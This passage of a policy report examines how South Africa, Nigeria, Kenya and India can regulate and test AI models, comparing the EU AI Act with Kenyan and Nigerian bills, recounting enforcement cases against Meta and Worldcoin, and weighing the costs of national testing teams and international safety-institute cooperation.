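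The stakes are higher for the pregnancy chatbot. South African law lets a woman end a pregnancy on request in the first 12 weeks, while Nigerian law allows it only to save her life. The same advice in English could be sound in Durban but expose a woman in Kano to prosecution. Someone who knows Nigerian law and clinics has to write the marking scheme for Nigeria, even if Singapore runs the software.

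## What can a law achieve when the state cannot test the model?

A government that can't test a model can pass a law requiring someone else to test it. The European Union did this with its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, and the drafters of Kenya's AI bill copied much of it. European officials can, at least in theory, check whether companies did the testing, but Kenya and Nigeria would have to enforce similar duties with few or no people who can test a model. All four countries also have older laws on data, consumers and public purchasing. Regulators and courts in Nigeria and Kenya have used these laws against foreign technology companies, and those cases are probably a better guide to what law can do than the AI bills.

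### Who checks what in Europe

The EU AI Act leaves most of the checking to the provider, the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to assess the risks, test the system and write technical documentation. For most high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers, the provider then carries out the required conformity assessment itself, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product.

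Outside assessors, called notified bodies, check some biometric systems and products that already needed an outside check, including many medical devices. A notified body is usually a testing company that a national authority has approved and the provider pays. The health ministry's pregnancy chatbot might need such a check in Europe if it counted as a medical device. National authorities can also inspect products already on sale and demand the provider's files.

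The EU's AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which the EU's AI Office enforces. Developers must document their models and give information to the companies that build on them. If training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must then test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate the model itself or hire experts to do so. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

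Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year worldwide, of which $20 million comes from Nigeria. The EU could fine it up to $600 million under these rules. The maximum under Nigeria's e-governance bill would be $400,000.

Europe's own system is late. As Buza and Taha note, in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The technical standards that providers were supposed to follow weren't ready. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, did not publish its bill to give the Act full effect until June 2026 (Lynch and Davis, 2026, *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*).

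### What the two bills copied

Kenya's bill borrows heavily from the European Act, as TechCabal's *Kenya's AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026) points out. The law firm Oraro's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* reproduces the bill's clauses and comments on them. The four risk classes, the definitions of provider and deployer, the assessments before launch and the public register all have European equivalents. The drafters left out the European chapter on general-purpose models. They also left out notified bodies, and the future AI commissioner would do the "conformity audits" instead.

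Nigeria's drafters borrowed the general idea of regulating by risk but wrote their own text. A company's duties would depend partly on what it can afford, which is easier on start-ups than Kenya's text. Besides fining a company, NITDA could order it to compensate victims or give up the profits it made by breaking the law.

Under the National Assembly version from 2025, the minister is responsible for the annual report. Companies must take "impact assessment measures" in proportion to the risk, and NITDA can require an audit or an assessment when it wants one. This also differs from press accounts, in which companies would write an annual impact assessment.

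| | EU AI Act | Kenya's bill | Nigeria's bill (2025 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before launch | By the provider, or by a notified body for some products | By the provider and the deployer | No general requirement; NITDA may ask for one |
| Outside assessors | Notified bodies | None | Auditors accredited by NITDA |
| Rules for general-purpose models | Yes | None | None |
| Foreign provider must appoint a local representative | Yes, for high-risk systems and most general-purpose models | No | No |
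| Largest fine | Up to 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses | Five million shillings, plus administrative fines that later regulations would set | ₦10 million or 2% of Nigerian revenue, whichever is higher |

Both bills therefore omit the European rules for companies like OpenAI but keep versions of the rules for companies that use their models. Techpoint Africa's *Nigeria AI law* reports that a Nigerian start-up building on OpenAI's, Google's or Anthropic's models would have to meet the duties for its own product. In Kenya, the provider of a high-risk system would have to keep records of its training datasets for five years, but the firm that built the pregnancy chatbot has never seen the training data of the model it rents.

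### A file that nobody can check

If Kenya's bill became law, the firm would write a risk assessment and a human rights assessment before launching its chatbot. Because the customer is a ministry, the commissioner would have to review them. If the customer were a private clinic, nobody would have to read them unless the commissioner asked.

The commissioner's staff could check whether the file was complete, but not whether a claim such as "98% of replies in Kiswahili are safe" was true, and they would have little to measure it against. In Europe, a provider that follows the official technical standards is presumed to comply with the law. Kenya's standards bureau had only a draft code of practice for AI when the national strategy came out.

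Officials who cannot test a model would probably approve any file that looked complete. They could instead hold every file until they had hired an expert, but that would penalize the firms that had submitted files. Or they could accept a European certificate, which would be weak evidence of how well a chatbot works in Kiswahili. According to EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), Kenya's readiness depends partly on the capacity of the commissioner's office, and most of the detail depends on later regulations.

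A duty to write such a file still has some value. Some firms will find a problem while writing it. If a woman dies after a chatbot gives her bad advice, her family's lawyer can compare the file with the chatbot's replies. Anyone can also check whether a file exists, which mattered a great deal when a foreign company went to Kenya to scan people's eyes.

### Is the European text worth copying?

The simplest argument for copying European law is that it is already written. The ICT ministry is short of people who can draft a technical law, and European lawyers have argued over the definitions. A Kenyan company that sells to European hospitals will have to follow the European rules anyway, so it would gain from having similar rules at home. Large foreign companies have built their compliance systems around European law, so complying with a similar law elsewhere should cost them little.

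Nigeria provides some evidence for that last point. Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, told Premium Times that the privacy notices and consent options on Meta's platforms there belong to a global system shaped by stricter places such as Europe (*Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta*, allAfrica, 2026). If Nigerians get European settings without Nigerian enforcement, a Nigerian copy of the European law adds less than it seems to.

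The strongest objection, raised by Kenya's Senate committee, is the cost to small firms. Oraro's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) warned that even the disclosure duties could burden small businesses that use only low-risk tools such as mobile accounting software. Gichana added that existing regulators could do much of the commissioner's work. For instance, the Central Bank of Kenya already has rules on how banks adopt new technology.

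Copied law also becomes outdated. The EU amended its Act less than two years after it came into force, and a country that had copied the 2024 version would have to amend its own law or diverge from the EU's. Kenya's bill provides for a review every three years, which may be too slow.

Ready-made text can also end up in a bill without anyone reading it carefully. In Kenya's bill the offences are in clause 35, but the penalties apply to offences "under section 34", which is about public bodies, and a defence lawyer could exploit the mismatch. The clause on the AI office's budget refers to what "the Data Commissioner" thinks fit, so somebody probably copied it from Kenya's own Data Protection Act. These mistakes are easy to fix, and a committee that had gone through the bill clause by clause might have caught them.

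Borrowing from foreign law makes most sense for rules that a clerk could enforce, such as requirements to register or keep a file. The European rule that foreign providers must appoint a local representative would be the most useful of these to Kenya and Nigeria, but neither country's bill includes it.

### Older laws that ask less of officials

Regulators can enforce much existing law without testing a model, because they have to prove something about the company's conduct instead. These older laws would apply to the pregnancy chatbot as follows.

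| Tool | What officials would have to show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public procurement | The supplier broke a term of its contract | Covers only what the state buys |
| Data protection | The firm had no proper legal basis, or skipped a required assessment | Covers personal data, not bad advice |
| Consumer and competition law | The firm made a misleading claim or imposed unfair terms | Usually comes after the harm |
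| Sector regulators | A licensed clinic or bank skipped a required check | Reaches the licence holder, not the model's developer |
| Incident reporting | The firm knew of an incident and didn't report it | Depends on someone noticing |
| Courts | A particular system violates a particular right | Needs a petitioner, and often years |

Procurement is the easiest place to start because the ministry writes the contract. It could require the firm to name the model and version, give a month's notice before changing either, and wait for payment until the midwives have read the replies. If the firm switched to a cheaper model without notice, the ministry would only need to prove the switch.

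Consumer law has gone furthest in Nigeria. The Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) wrote rules for digital lenders, including those in the airtime lending market, which is worth about ₦400 billion. An industry association sued, and in July 2026 the Federal High Court in Lagos dismissed the case, as allAfrica's *Court Upholds FCCPC's Powers to Regulate Over N400bn Consumer Airtime Lending Market* (2026) reported. The commission resumed enforcement. The association has appealed, according to allAfrica's *Waspan Appeals Judgement Upholding FCCPC's Deon Regulations* (2026). If the ruling survives the appeal, it would suggest that a consumer regulator can write detailed rules for a digital product without waiting for a new Act.

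Sector rules are more exposed to politics. The Nigerian Communications Commission wrote a code that would require internet providers to notify it before using AI in network management or customer service, starting in August 2026. In July the communications ministry told regulators to keep things as they were on internet platforms and similar issues until the ministry had a national policy. By the time Buza and Taha published, the commission hadn't said whether the code would still take effect on time.

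Nigeria and India require organisations to report incidents, but mainly cyberattacks. Nigeria's cybercrime law gives them 72 hours to report one. India's computer emergency team gives them six hours, and its 2022 list of reportable incidents includes attacks on AI systems. Neither rule was written for harmful medical advice, such as a chatbot telling a bleeding woman to rest. Adding that category would take a form, an inbox and someone to read the reports, so it's surprising that the idea has attracted so little attention. Reports can't replace tests, since a patient who gets bad advice in Yoruba may never learn that it was bad, but they would show officials where to send the midwives.

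### Nigeria against Meta

Three Nigerian regulators together imposed penalties of about $290 million on Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, without having to examine an algorithm. They were the FCCPC, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) and the advertising regulator ARCON, all far smaller than Meta. A private-law ruling followed in 2026.

| Who acted | Penalty | Outcome |
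|---|---|---|
| FCCPC | $220 million | A tribunal upheld it in April 2025; Meta was negotiating a settlement in September 2026 |
| NDPC | $32.8 million | The NDPC set its orders aside in an October 2025 settlement |
| ARCON | ₦60 billion | A court struck it down in June 2026 |
| A judge in Lagos | $100,000 | Ruled in September 2026, with eight weeks to comply |

Nigeria's FCCPC did best, and said the tribunal had backed it on nearly every contested issue (FCCPC, 2025). Meta then told an appeals court that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria, according to Dawn's *Facebook could be shut in Nigeria, Meta warns*. The commission called this a calculated move to stir up the public. The payment deadline passed in June 2025. Techpoint Africa's *Meta and FCCPC continue tussle* (2025) reported that all the services were still running two months later, though it was unclear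 whether Meta had paid. More than a year later, Meta was seeking an out-of-court deal after losing its first appeal, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026).

The NDPC's case went worse. After a 17-month investigation, it ordered Meta to get specific consent before using people's data for targeted advertising, to assess how its algorithms affect human rights, and to stop sending data abroad without approval. Meta sued and threatened to leave. The settlement replaced the orders with a promise that Meta would use its "best endeavours" to improve, and Meta agreed to pay the commission's legal fees. As far as Ndatse could tell, Meta's services didn't change much either.

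Accounts conflict on whether Meta paid the fine. The settlement that Premium Times obtained wrote off the fine and required no other payment from Meta. But the commission's spokesman later said that Meta had paid part of the fine to the government and covered the rest through joint projects, including privacy awareness campaigns on Facebook, according to TheNigeriaLawyer.

ARCON lost because the judge found that it had exceeded its powers and denied Meta's Nigerian company a fair hearing, according to Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON's N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria* (2026). Neither reason involved technology, so good lawyers could help even a regulator that can't test models avoid such mistakes.

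The $100,000 penalty against Meta is the smallest but may have the widest effect. *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports the Lagos judge's ruling that a contract with users isn't a legal basis for profiling them for advertising. The NDPC had ordered something close to this and then given it up. The eight weeks ran out in November. A higher court may disagree, but until then other users can cite the ruling, including against other companies.

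### Kenya and the iris scans

In 2023 thousands of Kenyans queued to have their irises scanned in exchange for tokens from Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the American company behind the project. Kenya's data protection commissioner found that the company had sent sensitive data abroad without confirming the safeguards, according to JURIST's *Office of Data Protection Commissioner finds WorldCoin violated data protection regulations* (2023). A parliamentary committee reported that the project continued even after a High Court order.

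The High Court ruled on the substance in May 2025. According to Katiba Institute's *Institute welcomes deletion of unlawful data by Worldcoin* (2026), it found that the company had collected the scans without authorisation, had never registered as a data processor and had skipped the compulsory impact assessment. The judge ordered the company to delete the data. Nation's *Worldcoin intrigues of data privacy* reports that Kenyan officials travelled to Germany, where the servers were, to watch the deletion. In January 2026 the commissioner's office announced that the data had been deleted, in a notice quoted in Kagonye's *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans* (2026).

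Worldcoin in Kenya is the clearest success among these cases, though it took more than two years. The court could rule without knowing how iris recognition works, because a required assessment did not exist, which was easy to prove. The case would have been much harder if the company had filed a long, misleading assessment. The state could also physically stop Worldcoin because it relied on people and scanning devices in Kenyan shopping centres, which a chat app does not need.

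Deletion is a hard remedy to apply to language models. Officials can watch someone erase a database of scans, but a model trained on Kenyans' data does not keep what it learned from them in a separate file that can be deleted.

Kenya's courts have been less willing to stop AI in general. Three activists asked the High Court in Kerugoya to bar the government from deploying "high-risk" AI systems until there were proper safeguards. On 5 February 2026 Justice Edward Muriithi agreed that the matter was urgent but refused the order because it was too wide to grant without hearing the other side (Walter, 2026, *Petitioners in court to stop deployment of high-risk AI systems in Kenya*). He set a hearing for 19 February, but its outcome is unclear. The petitioners also complained that the state had no institution with the expertise to oversee AI, according to Nation's *Case seeking to compel State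 to develop AI framework certified urgent*.

Five weeks later, the same courts moved much faster on a narrower complaint. A petition against a system of automated traffic fines reached the High Court on 10 March, and a judge suspended the system two days later (JURIST's *High Court suspends automated traffic fines system, testing due process rights* (2026)). The petition concerned one system and one right, the right to a hearing before a penalty. Lawyers who want a court to act on AI would probably do better to challenge a particular product than a category that no Kenyan law defines.

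### India's two-week permission rule

India instead tried requiring approval first. On 1 March 2024, the IT ministry sent platforms an advisory saying they needed the government's explicit permission to offer "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The advisory came days after Google's Gemini gave an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi that angered the government.

The advisory set no test or pass mark and named no office to examine the models. It was also unclear whether the ministry had the legal power to demand permission. Founders and investors protested, and within days a junior minister said the rule was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement but still required platforms to label unreliable models and warn users that the models' answers could be wrong.

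The labelling requirement survived because users can see whether a label is there. The permission rule would have required the ministry to judge models it couldn't test, so it would probably have ended up approving companies it trusted or liked. Those are poor grounds for judging safety, and they would have made it tempting to use the rule for censorship. The incident with Gemini gave critics reason to worry about that.

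### Absent companies, tariffs and downloads

All these tools work better on a company with something to lose in the country. Meta has a Nigerian subsidiary and tens of millions of users there. A developer that sells only API access may have no office, staff or bank account in Nigeria or Kenya, which would leave a court that ruled against it with nothing to seize.

Two further Nigerian bills would require a local presence, one for organisations, including AI operators, that process Nigerians' personal data and the other for foreign data companies. The second would also require companies to store Nigerian user data in the country. Adaramola explains that foreign companies that train AI on Nigerian data would also have to pay 2% of their Nigerian revenue into an AI fund and do at least 30% of their research using that data in Nigeria. A local office is a reasonable demand of a company with millions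 of users, but a small developer facing all these requirements would probably block users in Nigeria.

Threats to leave deserve some scepticism, since Meta made them in two cases and stayed. Companies do sometimes leave, though usually not for long. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there, added privacy notices, an age check and a way to opt out of training, and returned within about a month. EU privacy law backed Italy's order, and Nigeria's ministers would have to wonder whether OpenAI would make the same effort for a market that pays far less.

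Acting together would help regulators. The NDPC joined 61 data protection authorities in a statement on AI-generated images of real people, and a company can't easily threaten to leave 61 jurisdictions, but the statement doesn't impose fines.

The US government can also put pressure on countries that regulate American technology companies. In a February 2025 memorandum, President Trump told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations that he thought unfair to those companies. That August he threatened to restrict chip exports to countries with such rules. India, with its publicly subsidised chips, has more to lose from such restrictions than the other three countries.

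India has already given way on tax. It introduced a levy on foreign companies' online advertising in 2016 and another on their online sales in 2020. In January 2021 the US Trade Representative found that the sales levy discriminated against American companies, and prepared tariffs on Indian goods. India ended the sales levy in 2024. It dropped the advertising levy in April 2025, while it was negotiating over trade with the United States. India had other reasons, including a global tax agreement, but the timing suggests that US pressure played a part.

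Most of the disputes have been about taxes, data and platforms, and there is much less evidence of American pressure over AI safety rules. A disclosure rule that applies equally to Chinese, American and Indian developers should be easier to defend than a levy on foreigners. It might still draw American pressure, because the February memorandum covered regulation in general.

Even after a government accepts American terms, its courts may find that they violate the constitution. In December 2025 a Kenyan judge halted a health agreement with the United States while the court considered a challenge to it. An earlier order had suspended the parts involving the transfer of medical data, according to JURIST's *High Court halts Kenya-US health deal over constitutional concerns* (2025).

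Most of these legal controls do not work on open-weight models. When Italy's authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights. A regulator can order a bank or a clinic to stop using an open-weight model, and the organisation will usually obey. The state would have to rely on ordinary fraud law against a fraudster running a private copy.

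### Documents written for California

Importing states can also read what other governments make developers publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest of them must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a report summarizing their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires incident reports within 72 hours. In the EU, developers publish a summary of their training data, while the fuller documents go to the AI Office and to companies building on the model.

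A ministry in Abuja can read the public documents for free, and a few are useful. The Californian report has to list the languages the model supports. If Hausa isn't on the list, a local firm selling a Hausa chatbot built on that model should have to explain why. A procurement officer could ask for this explanation without technical knowledge.

Most of the rest concerns catastrophic risk, which California defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Bad advice given to pregnant women one at a time doesn't count, however many receive it. Developers do the assessments themselves and may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. A good report therefore contains the developer's promises and some evidence for them. Smaller developers probably fall below the law's threshold, including some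 of the Chinese companies whose open-weight models a ministry could most easily afford to run.

The more valuable documents aren't public. California keeps incident reports confidential, and a firm in Nairobi has no right under European law to the documents that a firm in Berlin can get. A short law in Kenya or Nigeria could require any developer whose model is on sale locally to give the government whatever it files in California, New York or Brussels, on the same day. This would add little work for developers, and officials could notice a missing filing without having to judge what the filings contain.

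The state would need someone who could understand a developer's reports and a secure place to keep them. A report that a model helped someone attack a power grid is sensitive, and a developer could reasonably refuse to send it to an office that might leak it.

This approach also depends on foreign legislatures. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. If California's law fell, a Nigerian rule requiring copies of Californian filings would no longer produce any documents. A better draft would list the required documents, such as the risk framework, the report on each new model and the incident reports, so that the duty remained even without California's law. But Nigeria would then be alone in enforcing a requirement that no American law imposed.

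## Is testing frontier models a good use of scarce public capacity?

An official who can understand a developer's risk report could instead be securing the tax agency's computers or getting clinics online. South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and India all have more jobs like these than people able to do them. Some critics would put electricity and internet access ahead of testing foreign models, and others would first tackle fraud, improve working conditions or build a national model. Since 2023 the international AI summits have moved towards the critics' priorities.

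### From fifteen mentions to none

Singh and colleagues counted references to "AI safety" in the four summit declarations.

| Summit | References to AI safety | Endorsed by |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 14 | 10 countries and the EU |
| Paris, February 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 0 | 92 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |

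The agenda had changed, although counting a phrase is a crude measure of this and the New Delhi declaration did discuss "secure and trusted AI". At Bletchley, governments worried about catastrophic misuse and loss of control. In New Delhi, only one of seven working groups dealt with trusted AI. The others covered subjects such as skills, inclusion and access to computing, and the organisers promoted uses of AI in farming, health and schools.

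The number of signatures grew partly because the later texts committed signatories to less. Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris, and Britain complained that the statement did too little to address national security. Both signed in New Delhi, where the American delegation also said it strongly opposed any global governance of AI.

Indian writers mostly welcomed the change. Vinod Rai, once the Indian government's chief auditor, praised the summit for adding development and inclusion to a discussion that had centred on safety and frontier risks (Rai (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*). Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India thinks the new direction will be hard to reverse when the series moves to Geneva in 2027. Her colleague Tejas Bharadwaj is more reserved and wants the Swiss to raise the question of who will audit models for countries that can't afford to do it themselves.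 A month before the summit, Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026) of the Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank, warned that India could end up on the margins of rule-making if it neglected extreme risks.

Written verdicts from the other three countries are harder to find. South Africa had endorsed neither of the first two declarations.

### Power lines before benchmarks

The World Bank makes the best-known case for spending on other things first. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI, as quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026). The Bank wants them to adapt cheap, specialised tools to local languages and needs while they improve power, connectivity and skills. About 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa are offline, according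 to the Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*. Reuters' *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve* (2026) reports an IMF estimate that AI could add about 4% to the region's output over a decade if power, connectivity and skills improve, and almost nothing if they don't.

Adoption figures seem to support the Bank. The table below shows the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI, from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The numbers of users are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying each share by the country's working-age population.

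| Country | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Rough number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 19.3% | 23.1% | 10 million |
| India | 14.2% | 17.6% | 170 million |
| Nigeria | 8.7% | 10.1% | 13 million |
| Kenya | 7.8% | 8.7% | 3 million |

In Britain, 42.2% of working-age people used AI. By the second quarter of 2026, the average was 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), and the gap was still widening.

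The African figures are unreliable. Microsoft gives Nigeria the same share as 11 other West African countries. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft assigns a regional average where it has too little data, so Nigeria's figure probably isn't a measurement of Nigeria itself. For Kenya, Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*, reports a survey in which nearly all online adults had used an AI tool in the past month, but the survey excluded people who were offline. Microsoft extrapolates from activity on its own products, which is a poor fit for a country where most people go online by Android phone. The true share is probably between 8.7% and 97.5%, a range too wide to be much use for planning.

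National averages also hide how much large organisations use AI. *SA firms are all-in on AI, but most can't prove it pays* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that 93% of large organisations in South Africa use generative AI, though only 27% can measure its value. About 23% of formal firms in India use some form of AI. A Microsoft survey reported in Rediff's *India's AI Professionals Redefine Workflows, Outpacing Global Peers* (2026) found that 32% of Indians who use AI at work run agents in multi-step tasks, twice the global average. Microsoft sells such agents, so it benefits from a high figure. People in Limpopo who have never used a chatbot may still depend on a bank or hospital that uses one.

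The argument for foundations counts heavily against a government building its own frontier model, but much less against a small testing team, which costs far less. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) also lists institutional quality among the gaps to close, and an office that can check what the state buys is part of that. The Global Center on AI Governance saw no contradiction in asking whether African governments were turning to AI too early while regretting that Kenya's strategy hadn't called for an African safety institute.

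### The price of fifteen engineers

A government that copied the French testing department's staff of fifteen and paid $60,000 per person, including overheads, would spend $900,000 a year. Computing, translators and clinicians would add $600,000, for a total of $1.5 million. The $60,000 figure is a guess, and a team good enough to interest OpenAI might cost twice as much.

The $1.5 million team would cost about 0.7% of the average annual budget of India's AI mission, but more than three times what the mission's safety component gets. In Nigeria, the same sum is a sixth of the ₦12 billion the government put into six digital research clusters. For Kenya, the only figure is an estimate that its strategy needs roughly $240 million a year, and South Africa's withdrawn draft gave no amounts.

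Connecting a rural household to the grid often costs about $1,000, so $1.5 million would connect about 1,500 households. That would matter to those households, but it wouldn't change a country's development.

Skilled staff are the bigger constraint. allAfrica's *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (2026) mentions that South Africa's revenue authority uses data analytics to choose whom to audit. If a testing team hired away two of the authority's best analysts, the lost tax revenue could easily exceed the team's whole computing bill. Losing fifteen such people would hurt Kenya's government much more than India's.

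### Harms that already have victims

Other critics want more oversight of AI but would aim it elsewhere. In 2023 the Ethiopian-born computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three colleagues argued that talk of hypothetical future dangers distracts from present ones, including the exploitation of workers. In a well-known example from Kenya, *Time* reported in January 2023 that an OpenAI contractor had paid Kenyans less than $2 an hour to label violent and abusive text. A labour inspector could act on that without running benchmarks, and the same is true of the unfair loan and hiring decisions that worried the Kenyan columnist Monyango.

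Fraud is the most expensive of these harms. According to Indian government figures, cyber fraud losses were about ₹22,800 crore ($2.7 billion) in 2024 and ₹19,800 crore in 2025. In South Africa, the banks' crime centre, SABRIC, counted nearly 98,000 cases of digital banking fraud in 2024, up from about 52,000 the year before. These totals don't show how much of the fraud involved AI, which victims usually can't tell.

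Most AI-related cases on record are individual incidents. In October 2025 India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, said she had seen several deepfake videos of herself online. A month earlier, Microsoft seized 338 websites from a phishing service that it traced to Nigeria and that had begun selling an AI add-on. Kenya's communications regulator publishes totals of "cyber threat events", but these rose from 2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to about 4.6 billion in the second, then fell to 842 million in the third. Swings that large probably reflect what the sensors happened to pick up rather than changes in crime.

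A frontier test would do little for most of these victims. If a model refuses to write a fake loan message in Hausa, the fraudster can switch to an open-weight model or write the message himself. Better identity checks at banks and more trained investigators would probably prevent more losses per dollar.

### A national model instead

Some would rather spend the money on reducing dependence on foreign models. Waslekar and colleagues fear that in a crisis, foreign owners could restrict access to models that India's defence and health services need. This is plausible, since the White House spent part of 2026 deciding which companies could use new American models. African policymakers have a different complaint, that large models leave out their languages. Adegoke (2026) calls this a major concern in *AI's uncertain opportunity for Africa*.

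A national model wouldn't end the dependence, though. Waslekar and colleagues themselves report that India imports nearly 85% of its semiconductors, so an Indian model would still need foreign chips. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends adapting existing AI to local languages and institutions, a cheaper course between building huge models and just importing finished tools. Open-weight models make that possible. DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, is already surging in popularity across Africa with help from partners such as Huawei, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026).

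A state that adapts its own model takes on the developer's job of making it safe. In the AfriGuard tests, small open-weight models did very badly on safety in African languages, so a ministry that hosted one would need testers more than a ministry that rented a frontier model would. People who want sovereign AI should therefore also want a testing team, which would cost a small fraction of what the model costs.

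### Dangers that cross borders

Waslekar and colleagues make the fullest Indian case for attention to extreme risks. Terrorists have usually had to smuggle people and material into India. AI could remove that need if it could guide someone already in the country through making a biological weapon. Dense cities and thin rural health services would help an outbreak spread. Waslekar and colleagues accept as valid the argument of many Indian scholars that this debate distracts from access and affordability, but say it neglects long-term security. They want a compulsory national security report on every advanced model that Indians build or import.

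All of this rests on scenarios rather than recorded attacks, but the evidence on hacking is firmer. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations worldwide and had broken into a few. Anthropic didn't name the victims, so outsiders can't tell whether any were in these four countries.

It is plausible but unproven that poorly defended countries will suffer more. In Interpol's 2025 survey of African countries, 90% said their ability to investigate or prosecute cybercrime needed significant improvement, and only 30% had a system for reporting incidents. A hospital with unpatched computers and nobody to call for help is in worse trouble than one in London. But richer countries also attract attackers because they have more money.

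The case for caring about frontier risks is stronger than the case for every country running its own frontier tests. Results on models' dangerous abilities carry over well between countries, so repeating a British hacking study in Nigeria would probably just confirm its findings. The same money could pay people to patch Nigerian servers.

The patching team still needs to know what to worry about. Somebody has to read the British report, check whether Nigerian banks use the tested software, and notice if the reports stop, as the American ones seemed to have by August.

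### Commission, read and challenge

That suggests a more modest aim, in which a state could pay others to run most tests and keep a few people who can specify the work and understand and challenge the results. Bharadwaj's idea of shared, independent audits is similar, and he also wants developing countries to have access to evaluation tools.

If a supplier tells the health ministry that 98% of its chatbot's replies are safe, a competent reader would ask how many questions the testers used and in which languages, who marked the answers, and whether "safe" included replies that made no sense. If the supplier had tested 50 questions in English, the ministry could make it repeat the test. This work doesn't require a laboratory, and four people with a small budget for contractors might cost $400,000 a year.

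These people would have to run some tests themselves. Someone who has never set up a model won't suspect that a missing instruction lowered its score, and someone who has never compared a judge model's marks with the Yoruba replies it was marking will trust the marks too much. Two or three cheap safeguard tests a year on products the government already buys would keep them in practice and produce results useful to the public.

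This approach has weak points. A reader can challenge a developer's claims about a closed model, but the developer needn't answer. Independent contractors are scarce, and some will need future work from the companies they test. If Washington cuts off the foreign institutes, there may be no results to read. A minister can also ignore good advice, so the team should sit where its opinion can stop a purchase, such as in Nigeria's NITDA or a national treasury.

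This is about the right size for Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. It takes few people away from other work, and it strengthens procurement whether or not the worst predictions about AI come true. It is too modest for India, which has chips, engineers and bargaining power. Indian officials have said publicly that the most powerful models worry them, so they have less excuse for relying on what others choose to publish.

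## How can safety institutes share the ability to test?

Officials who commission and read tests need somebody else to run the hardest ones. Ten governments and blocs already cooperate on testing through the Network. Of South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and India, only Kenya is a member. Joining doesn't by itself give a country the ability to test a model, so the benefit depends on what members share with each other.

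### What the Network has and lacks

The Network began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with the American institute as its first chair. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, renamed the Network and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

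The members publish reports on their joint tests, shared guidance on how to test, and papers by individual institutes on questions the members haven't settled together. AISI says the next guidance will focus on agents.

The founding document of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a short mission statement (2024). Members planned to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and "inclusion", which covers sharing information and technical tools with countries at every level of development. All four plans include the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member can withhold a test result without breaking a promise. The statement isn't a treaty, sets up no common budget and gives members no power over developers, who deal with each government separately.

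NIST's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* lists more than $11 million in initial funding for work on synthetic content, such as AI-made images and recordings that people could mistake for real ones. Governments and foundations kept the money in their own programmes. The only item meant mainly for poorer countries was $3.8 million from the American aid agency USAID for responsible AI in the countries where it worked. The Trump administration closed USAID in July 2025, and it isn't clear how much of the $3.8 million the agency had spent by then.

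The mission statement doesn't explain how a country joins. The United States announced the founding members, and CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) describes Kenya as the final member "at this stage", which suggests that more were expected, but none had joined by July 2026. A country doesn't seem to need an institute to join, since Kenya and Australia had none when they did. It would presumably have to ask Britain, the coordinator, and persuade the other members.

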